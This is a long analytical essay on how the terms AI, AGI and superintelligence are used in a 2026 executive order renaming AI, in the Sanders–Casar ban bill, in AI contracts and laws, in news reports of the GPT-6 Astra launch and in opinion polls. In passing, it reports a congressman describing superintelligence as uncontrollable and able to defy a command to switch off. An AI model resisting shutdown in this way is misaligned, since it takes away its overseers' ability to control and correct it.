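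An ordinary spam filter passes this test. It is a program that people have given an objective, keeping junk out of an inbox. It takes in each message and users' past reports of junk, and from those reports it has built a statistical model of the words and senders typical of junk. It uses the model to predict whether a new message is junk, then delivers or diverts the message, which changes what the owner of the inbox sees. A film recommender also passes, using viewing histories instead of junk reports. A filter that only checks a list of banned senders would probably fail, because it builds no model.

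Under the US government's official terminology, a spam filter is "Super Intelligence". The definition sets no minimum for generality, level or autonomy, so even a bad spam filter qualifies.

Such a wide definition suited its original purpose, since a law about research should cover modest systems as well as impressive ones. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it too, but added a much narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". This was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and abilities that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs to make biological weapons. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but his own June 2026 order on advanced AI has a comparable category, "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*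 explains this category as a way of treating such systems as technology with both civilian and military uses. The administration therefore already had a term for the systems that its September order praises and could have renamed only those, but it renamed all AI for a reason that applies to a handful of frontier models.

The order partly acknowledges the mismatch. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition that "reflects the capabilities described" in its opening section, and to say whether this should replace the existing definition of AI. On December 6, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still described the 2021 definition as the one in force and mentioned no replacement. Kratsios may have met the deadline without the proposal becoming public, because he owed it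 only to the president. Changing the definition in law would still require an act of Congress, and Democrats take control of both houses in January.

The legal effect is small for now. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, an analysis for companies, concludes that the order changes terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. It advises government contractors to check that requirements using the new name are otherwise unchanged. It predicts confusion later if Congress adopts a new definition and states keep the old one.

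Lawyers can look up a definition, but most people who come across the name never will. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, compares the order to Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake. The comparison is fair as politics, but "superintelligence" already had another meaning, whereas no other sea was called the Gulf of America when Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico.

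### Who has taken up the name

Giella reports that federal officials have mostly complied, though not consistently. A State Department web page describes Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed".

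America.gov shows the problem more clearly than any of these. It is a chatbot that answers plain-language questions about government services, and the government expects it to handle passport renewals later. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House used the new term in describing it. Someone who has heard that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and then sees a government help desk described this way, may reasonably conclude that the warnings were silly. The same description may lead someone else to conclude that the government is acting irrationally.

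Trump has also tried to get people outside the government to use the name. In October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports. On November 28, the day of Kratsios's deadline, he was annoyed that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

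The SEC would find it hard to make companies use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains that the SEC could issue guidance or send companies questions about their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The SEC has adopted the term itself. On December 3 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement whose title begins "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order's definition, "super intelligence" can include a program that has learned to flag unusual invoices.

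A mandatory name would do the most harm in the documents that the SEC regulates. When a company tells investors that it is building superintelligence, or lists superintelligence as a business risk, they learn something about its plans or concerns. They could no longer learn this from the word if every company had to use it for software that checks invoices. The SEC has power over terms partly to keep companies from using ones that confuse investors.

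It is unclear whether technology companies are adopting "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, the Straits Times reports, and after the September lunch, executives and officials presented an accord on developing Super Intelligence safely. But DNA India's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Mark Zuckerberg referring only to "the technology", and Dario Amodei talking about winning "safely" without naming the technology. These short quotations may mean little, though Zuckerberg has promoted "personal superintelligence" for more than a year and could easily have used the word.

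The day after Trump signed, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government might use. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who joins the House leadership in January, guaranteed on December 1 that the new Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence".

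Lieu's proposal restores the minimum level of ability that the order removed. But people will disagree about what counts as "close to", since an executive who believes progress is continuous will say that the next model is close, and a sceptic will say that no model is. Lieu also limits the term to language models, although Bostrom's definition covers a superintelligence built by any method. The proposal would work well enough as a rule for speeches but not as a legal test, and Lieu doesn't use it as one in his own legislation.

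### Banning superintelligence

The executive branch promotes Super Intelligence, while a bill in Congress would send people to prison for developing it. The contradiction is only in the wording, but the bill's own wording has also changed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced their ban on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra. Over the next three weeks, the sponsors described what the bill would prohibit in three different ways.

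*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, applied the ban to systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that point. A machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI by most definitions. It may fall short of AGI, because "a broad range" leaves out many tasks. A prosecutor could reasonably have argued that the ban already covered the agents on sale that month.

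On September 14 Casar described the target differently in an interview, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, which the radio station WQCS (2026) carried. He compared superintelligence to a superweapon that is smarter than humans, "impossible for us to control", and able to defy a command to switch off. Including loss of control in the word's meaning makes the ban easy to defend, because hardly anyone wants to legalise an uncontrollable weapon, but it also hides the main dispute. Many people who want to build superintelligence believe they can control it, so they wouldn't accept that the bill, as Casar described it, applies to them.

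The version the sponsors introduced on September 23 was narrower than the first. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their announcement, which defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The word "match" is gone, so a system that only equals people is no longer covered. The definition is still less demanding than Bostrom's, which requires a system to exceed people *greatly* and in *virtually all* domains. It also doesn't specify which humans a system must exceed. If a system's abilities are as uneven as Astra's, whether it exceeds "human" performance in "most" domains depends on how someone lists the domains.

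A system can also fall under the ban by having enough capability "to destroy or disempower humanity". The system doesn't have to be general. A specialised one that could design a sufficiently deadly virus might qualify even if it couldn't hold a conversation. This half of the definition is closer to what worries the sponsors, and it could be written without the word "superintelligence".

There is a good argument for the low bar. A ban that took effect only once a machine greatly exceeded people at virtually everything might come too late, because the machine might by then be able to resist it. A law meant to prevent superintelligence has to stop developers before they reach it. But the bill carries sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A developer who has to guess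 whether a model exceeds humans in 49% or 51% of domains can't know whether the law forbids it.

Besides the ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause applies to systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and objects to headlines that treat the pause, the new department and the permanent ban as a single measure. Landes is right to object, because the parts cover very different systems. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it above that threshold. The poll Casar cites, in which about 70% of Americans support banning superintelligence, is evidence of support for the ban but much weaker evidence of support for the pause.

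The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a far narrower target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and contrasts these with "innovative AI tools", which it expects to bring health and prosperity. The prohibition would not cover any chatbot now on the market, so a person can sign the statement and use Claude without inconsistency. It also would not cover AGI, if AGI means a machine with the abilities of one educated adult.

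The Statement is vaguer about the activity it would prohibit. A ban has to apply to the work that leads to a superintelligence, and the Statement doesn't specify where that work begins. People who think today's models lead directly to superintelligence would count training a successor to Astra as "development of superintelligence". Many signatories probably hadn't considered whether it counts. A law would have to settle that question, although a short public statement doesn't need to.

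The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) has since quoted the Statement's demand in a draft bill, dated March 24, that proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres. The draft attributed the demand to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders. The quotation, one of several in the draft, has some relevance because developers need data centres to train more powerful models. But data centres also run the chatbots and medical research tools that the Statement welcomes. A signatory who wanted no superintelligence but many more hospitals using AI would have been surprised to see the demand quoted there.

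### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology also depended on the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the deal gave it rights to the technology only up to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, using the definition in the company's Charter, which is based on paid work. The two companies therefore had reason to interpret that definition differently. OpenAI could free itself from its biggest investor by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to want a later declaration because it would lose access.

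In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet it by developing systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. A popular enough chatbot could pass that test without becoming more capable. The test was harder to dispute than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is presumably why the companies chose it.

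OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement again in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that came after AGI, so the declaration would no longer end its access. It would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. The companies didn't say in the announcement what definition the panel would use.

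In April 2026 they removed that as well. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology achieves. So when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September that AGI had arrived, it didn't affect the payments. A year earlier, the same claim might have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

The companies tried using a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts to decide when AGI had been reached, and ended with dates and a cap. Despite having good lawyers and a great deal at stake, they seem never to have found a definition of "AGI" that both would rely on. That supports Sam Altman's complaint that the term is very poorly defined. It also suggests that when a vague term becomes expensive, companies use something measurable instead.

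### "General-purpose AI" and laws that count

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for "general-purpose AI models", which have applied since August 2025. It defines these as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. "General" describes what people can use the model for, but a reader who knows the abbreviation "AGI" can easily mistake these for rules about human-level machines. The difference is clearer in other languages. The French text uses *IA à usage général* (AI for general use), whereas AGI is *intelligence artificielle générale*.

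The definition of a general-purpose model does not require it to match a human. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it is suited only to a narrow task such as transcribing speech. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and would qualify. This use of "general" is close to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's plain sense of the word. Someone who misreads the term may believe that Europe has officially recognised AGI, or that its rules cover only future machines and not the model inside ChatGPT.

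The Act adds stricter duties for the most powerful of these models, such as testing for and reducing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sanders and Casar's pause uses the same figure, but their American bill would make the developer stop, while the European law lets it continue with the extra duties.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, would take roughly 12 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and 116 days to reach 10²⁶.

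California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year before Trump's order, uses the higher figure. It defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must, among other things, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. People can tell whether the law applies without deciding whether a model is AGI or close to superintelligence.

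Here is how the texts would apply to three real systems. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation its training takes, so the entries for its models under the numerical tests are based on estimates.

| Text | Test | Spam filter | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" order | Statutory definition of AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU "general-purpose AI" | Wide range of tasks; 10²³ operations as a guide | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
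| Sanders–Casar pause | More than 10²⁵ operations | Not covered | Probably covered | Almost certainly covered |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Probably not | Probably covered |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Not covered | Not covered | Open to dispute |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

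The text that covers the most and the one that covers the least both use the word "superintelligence".

Numerical thresholds measure something other than what lawmakers care about. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. A system's performance also depends on more than its training. Astra got very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games in two set-ups, but a law that counts training operations would treat both set-ups the same.

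Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, illustrates another gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These tests don't use the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" and can be checked from a company's accounts. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it may not reach a breach like that one. It may also miss a company's most capable model, which is often unreleased and has earned nothing.

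## How does news coverage mix the three?

Most people first learn of an executive's claim or a new law from a news story, where a reporter or editor has already chosen what to call the AI system. Researchers have studied AI coverage closely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they have mostly measured its tone and topics, so it is hard to say how often the news confuses chatbots, AGI and superintelligence.

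### What researchers have counted

The most direct attempt to measure this is Kaiser's *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, a short article for the journalism site Nieman Lab. It uses Media Cloud, a database of online news, to chart how often US media referred to different types of AI each month from November 2020 to November 2023. Journalists typically wrote "AI" instead of "generative AI" (systems that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT) or "AGI". Kaiser argues that this spreads misinformation because films gave people a picture of "AI" decades before they could use any, so the word alone makes them think of that imagined machine when the story is about a chatbot.

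Kaiser's chart of word counts is good evidence that journalists used a vague word, but much weaker evidence that readers took "AI" to mean AGI. A story with "AI" in the headline and "ChatGPT" in the first sentence adds to the total for "AI" but probably confuses nobody. Kaiser also points out that only 18% of Americans had used a system like ChatGPT at the time, while more than half were concerned about AI. But people can sensibly worry about a technology they don't use, and "AI" also covers face recognition and military drones.

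For *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) closely read 86 New York Times articles, mostly about what chatbots could do, selected from 866 search results covering November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis also read six companies' chatbot pages and the public statements of 17 prominent figures, and found four ingredients of hype. Companies presented text predictors as sources of knowledge, journalists and users panicked about chatbots' uncanny replies, the press portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle, and public figures talked of apocalypse or salvation.

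News coverage most easily confuses a product with superintelligence when it quotes technology executives. Bareis cites a tweet that Elon Musk sent soon after ChatGPT's release: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." The first sentence is about a chatbot, and the second is about something that didn't exist yet. Journalists added drama too. Bareis found that the New York Times used battle metaphors more than the chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

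Bareis covers only one newspaper and doesn't count how often each ingredient appears, so the study shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The study also substitutes present systems for future ones when it treats a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training as part of the hype about chatbots. The letter asked for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which excluded the chatbots people were then using, though a warning about future systems may help to sell present ones.

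*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT's launch, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between November 30, 2022 and February 1, 2023. The study classified each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT and identified users' occupations and countries. The discussion became more critical, mainly because the people who joined later were more sceptical, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to join early and like ChatGPT, while people who write for a living tended to join later and like it less.

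These tweets were about one named product. Tracking the tone of news "about AI" is harder, because both the speakers and the systems they discuss can change. Coverage could become gloomier because more of it was about superintelligence, even if nobody thought worse of chatbots.

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared in leading American newspapers before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, and disappointment with AI was more common than hype. The few that used either term tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. If the serious press now mixes up chatbots, AGI and superintelligence, it probably started doing so recently.

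### The missing measurement

No content analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to sort articles by whether they are about a chatbot, AGI or superintelligence. Researchers have sorted coverage in other ways. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares countries by the types of risk their news covers. For Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles by sentiment, subject and type of outlet, and rated 47% of them positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzes the volume, sentiment, sources and themes of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news, including "AI versus human", but does not separate AI already in use from imagined AI.

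For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI", published from January 2022 to September 2024. The search returned 48,201 articles. An automated filter kept the 8,924 in which AI was a central topic, and the researchers added 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison. Two language models then extracted the moral of each story. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for the more negative tone of North American news generally. By their estimate, 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those about other topics.

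That counts against the idea that American journalists are especially hostile to AI. But the study counts a story about a lawyer whose chatbot invented court cases together with a story about human extinction, since the moral of both can be caution.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) comes closest to measuring how news coverage mixes the three. Nguyen and Wischnewski collected 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Their automated search found that only 1,631 of these, about 9%, centred on language models, and more than four-fifths of that group mentioned ChatGPT. So most news about AI in those years wasn't mainly about chatbots or the models behind them, though the study doesn't show how much of the rest was about AGI rather than chips, regulation or medical scanners.

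Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that 45.5% of news articles centred on language models presented the technology as acting by itself, but only 8.8% explicitly described it as having a mind. The New York Times headline that quoted Bing's chatbot as wanting to be alive was therefore unusual, which is partly why it was memorable.

Watters's *Expecting AGI* examines what US national newspapers have led readers to expect of AGI. This approach can find articles that use the term "AGI", but is likely to miss those that discuss AGI and call it "AI". To measure how coverage mixes the three, coders would have to go through each article claim by claim, because one article can describe a product, quote a forecast of AGI and end by discussing extinction. They would also have to decide what each speaker meant, which is often unclear even to specialists.

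### How a story changes its subject

**Headlines drop cautious words.** Fried's launch-day report on GPT-6 Astra had two titles. The headline on the page was "Welcome to the AGI era," attributed to OpenAI, while the title in the browser tab was that OpenAI "says it may represent AGI". The two are almost the same length, so lack of space can't explain why the first leaves out "may". A striking quotation makes a better headline. Bareis accuses the New York Times of the same practice, taking interview remarks out of context and printing them as bold headlines. Dropping "aims to" is more misleading, because a company that aims to build superintelligence is then described as a superintelligence company. The name Meta chose for its research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, also leaves out the aim.

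**"AI" is shorter than the precise terms**, which Kaiser admits are clumsier and might attract fewer clicks. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) calls the loosest use of the word "Zeitgeist AI", which can cover statistics, apps, robots or the internet in general. It quotes a 2022 German report which found that public bodies often described projects as AI when they used conventional software. The word is also used for the most extreme case. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) looked back at about six months of ChatGPT coverage and listed a headline in which the "Godfather of AI", Geoffrey Hinton, warned that "AI could kill humans". In Hinton's nickname, "AI" means a field of research, but in his warning it mainly means a future system cleverer than people. Someone whose only experience of AI was ChatGPT could not tell from the headline that the warning was mainly about a different kind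 of system.

Longer labels don't always prevent confusion. Rehak separates narrow AI from AGI but describes AGI as having consciousness and emotions, which none of the main definitions requires. Rehak and Greg Brockman would understand a headline about AGI differently.

**Reporters depend on the companies.** Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told CJR that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say" their technology will do. Vicsek and colleagues studied coverage from the year before ChatGPT. They found that 71% of articles were mainly positive when they quoted only people with a stake in the system under discussion, including university researchers who were building it. The share was 46% when articles also quoted others, and 12% when they quoted nobody with a stake. Sources may not cause the whole difference, since a reporter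 planning an exposé will call different people. But the hype they found was usually in one or two sentences connected with industry figures. Terms like "AGI" and "superintelligence" seem to enter stories through quotations, and company leaders use them for several different systems.

**Some coverage depicts chatbots as robots.** One headline on CJR's list called ChatGPT a "scarily intelligent robot". Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University spoke in CJR of the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding, since films have given people an image of active robots. A picture of a robot suggests a single creature with a body and its own plans, whereas a chatbot is software that answers millions of people at once. The studies of news text don't show how common such pictures are, and coverage of Astra's launch offers little support for Diakopoulos's complaint. Fried's report showed a prompt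 box turning into a flexing arm, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) showed the ChatGPT logo on a phone. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) came closest to science fiction, with a picture of astronauts gazing at an OpenAI constellation, made with OpenAI's own image generator.

**A story moves from a product to fears about AI.** Semafor's four-paragraph *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) begins with a product release and ends with public anxiety and a bill "to pause AI development". The bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would also ban superintelligence permanently, but the article doesn't mention the ban. Each sentence is reasonable in a short news brief, but a reader could easily conclude that the two lawmakers were reacting to Astra.

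Interviews are especially prone to mixing the three, because the speaker can switch from one to another without the interviewer noticing. Sometimes the switch is from AGI to chatbots. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), the interviewer asks the technology critic Max Read about journalists who expect AGI and call AI the biggest story of our time. Read replies that he doubts people will look back and think "it was all these chatbots" that mattered most. The journalists' prediction was about AGI, and chatbots are much easier to dismiss.

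### Ten reports of one launch

The launch of GPT-6 Astra is useful for comparing news coverage because reporters had much the same material. Brockman had said that he personally thought AGI was here and that readers could decide for themselves, while OpenAI's launch post made no such claim. A report could therefore go wrong by attributing Brockman's opinion to the company, overstating it, or using "AGI" in place of a description of what Astra does.

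Four of the ten reports attributed the claim to OpenAI, at least in part. Fried did so only in the headline. Franzen wrote that the company says Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI and added the definition from OpenAI's Charter, though Brockman hadn't said which definition he was using. According to Semafor, the company said Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, which is weaker than Brockman's personal view and stronger than anything in the launch post.

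An explainer in Hindustan Times attributes two executives' differing opinions to OpenAI as a whole. It sets Brockman's remarks beside Sam Altman's comment that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, and concludes that OpenAI is claiming to have reached a threshold while admitting that the threshold is hard to define. This makes the executives' disagreement look like the company contradicting itself.

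Other reports named the right speaker but strengthened the claim. Constantin's headline has Brockman saying that AGI "has arrived", although the article also quotes him leaving the decision to the reader. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in Russian, quotes him as saying that Astra's release "marks the transition" to the era of AGI, and includes no hedge. Translation can easily strengthen a claim in this way.

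Horne's coverage was among the most careful. The headline says that one of OpenAI's founders "thinks AGI is here", and the summary adds that the company isn't officially calling Astra AGI. Horne also includes Brockman's answer when asked whether Astra was AGI, which most of the others left out. Brockman said that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contracts and has become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That answer gave readers reason not to treat "Welcome to the AGI era" as a test result. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Business Standard also note that OpenAI doesn't formally claim in its own documents that Astra is AGI, and Business Standard asks what has changed, "separate from what Brockman said about it".

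| Report | Speaker of the AGI claim | Brockman's hedge | Astra described separately from AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forlini, Fortune | Brockman | Kept | Yes; the headline is about computer use |
| Horne, Android Authority | Brockman | Kept | Yes |
| NDTV | Brockman | Kept | Yes |
| Business Standard | Brockman | Kept | Yes |
| Fried, Axios | OpenAI in the headline, Brockman in the text | Kept in the text | Yes |
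| Hindustan Times | OpenAI in the headline, both in the text | Kept in a quotation | Yes |
| Franzen, VentureBeat | OpenAI, then Brockman | Partly kept ("likely") | Yes |
| Constantin, The Next Web | Brockman | Lost in the headline, kept in a quotation | Yes |
| InfoCity | Brockman | Lost | Yes |
| Semafor | OpenAI | Replaced with a new phrase | Barely |

Four of the ten reports distinguished chatbots, AGI and superintelligence from the headline onwards, though ten reports are too small a part of the coverage for that share to mean much. Nearly all described the product well, and none confused Astra with a superintelligence. Most of the errors were about who had made the claim and how firmly. Even a careful report can get the definition of AGI wrong. Forlini writes that OpenAI once defined it as a system able to do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as humans, but the Charter's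 word is "most". The difference matters because a system could meet the Charter's definition and still be very bad at thousands of jobs.

### The journalists' defence

Reporters get this vocabulary from their sources. If OpenAI's president welcomes the press to the AGI era, leaving out the word would be poor reporting. Prominent people also "flirt with the term AGI" and then retreat to something vaguer, as a columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) noticed, so a reporter has to choose which version to print.

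CJR's April 2025 interview with Read tests this defence. The New York Times columnists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose had recently warned that AGI might be close, and Klein wrote that people from AI companies and government kept telling him it was about to happen. Read thinks "AGI is coming" means almost nothing, because AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition. In his view, the term also helps companies raise money and makes people imagine a single moment, like Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch, although AI systems spread through business and politics over years. Read accepts that people in the industry talk this way, but says journalists should keep some distance from its framework. They can report that AI is powerful without using the term "AGI".

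Read is right that the sentence is too vague to check. But Klein was also reporting that many of his well-placed sources expected something enormous within two or three years. That was news even if none of them could define it, and it would have been hard to convey without the term. One of Read's arguments is also out of date. He warned that treating AGI as real strengthened Altman's position against Microsoft, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depends on AGI.

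Ignoring the subject would do harm too. Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, also for Nieman Lab, compares it to climate change, which journalists covered badly for decades after a NASA scientist warned the US Senate in 1988. Hashim wants journalists to take the possibility of AGI seriously, while Kaiser wants them to return readers' attention to the technology that exists. A newspaper could do both, as long as readers could tell which kind of article they were reading.

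The plea for short labels is reasonable up to a point. Kaiser's preferred term, "generative AI", covers both a picture generator and an agent that can break into a browser, so it wouldn't have told readers much about Astra. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, told CJR that breathless coverage is "systemic", a result of falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic. These pressures help explain hurried headlines but are a weaker excuse for them, since several of the launch reports had careful headlines on the same day.

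Some outlets did explain the terms. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* is about the lack of an agreed meaning of AGI. Business Standard explains how AGI differs from the "singularity". The Hindustan Times explainer describes AGI as a contested idea, despite its inaccurate headline.

Coverage as a whole may also contain less hype than its critics suggest. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the New York Times, the Dutch paper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that the papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, rather than simply promoting it. Magalhães thinks this still serves the big technology companies, because it leaves little room for people who want to resist the technology.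 This framing also encourages conflation that careful wording can't fix. A newspaper that assumes today's products will inevitably lead to something far more powerful has accepted, without arguing for it, that chatbots, AGI and superintelligence lie on one path.

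## What do people think they are being asked about?

In the autumn of 2026, several American polls found widespread fear of AI. It is harder to tell what people were afraid of, because most of the questions were just about "AI". Pollsters may therefore have combined answers about ChatGPT with answers about a machine that outthinks everyone alive.

### What comes to mind

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or language models. The answers common enough for Pew to list add up to 61%, so the remaining people gave rarer answers or none.

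AGI and superintelligence are not among the listed categories, but people may still think of them. Pew asked for a technology, which invites people to name something that exists, and counted only the first thing that came to mind. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may picture something different a minute later, when an interviewer brings up human extinction.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, describes two kinds of AI in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night, then brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots "killed everybody". If he thinks AI is developing too fast, he could mean either the trucks or the killer robots.

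The term also has more ordinary meanings. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) point out in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that on social media alone, "AI" can mean the program that chooses what appears in a feed, a fake account posing as a person, or the subject people are posting about. Their study draws on news articles, posts and interviews with 57 AI professionals, so it is better evidence of the range of meanings than of which ones the public has in mind.

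In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* (2025), 95% of adults had heard at least a little about AI and 47% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Pollsters don't seem to have measured how many people know the term "AGI", which is surprising given how many headlines in September were about its arrival. Some experts suspect that the public takes every warning about AI to be about chatbots. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the biggest misconception was that those warning of catastrophe "are talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models). That is one person's impression, but a pollster could easily test it.

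### What the pollsters asked

Questions about daily life come closest to asking about today's products. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked whether the "increased use" of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, asked about AI's present effect on society. Even these questions don't name a chatbot, so someone angry about a program that screens job applications gives the same answer as someone angry about Claude.

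Other questions specify neither a system nor a time. AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute, asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The academic survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). People who think chatbots are beneficial but superintelligence would be a catastrophe have no good answer. If they choose 4, researchers can't tell them from people who think AI hardly matters.

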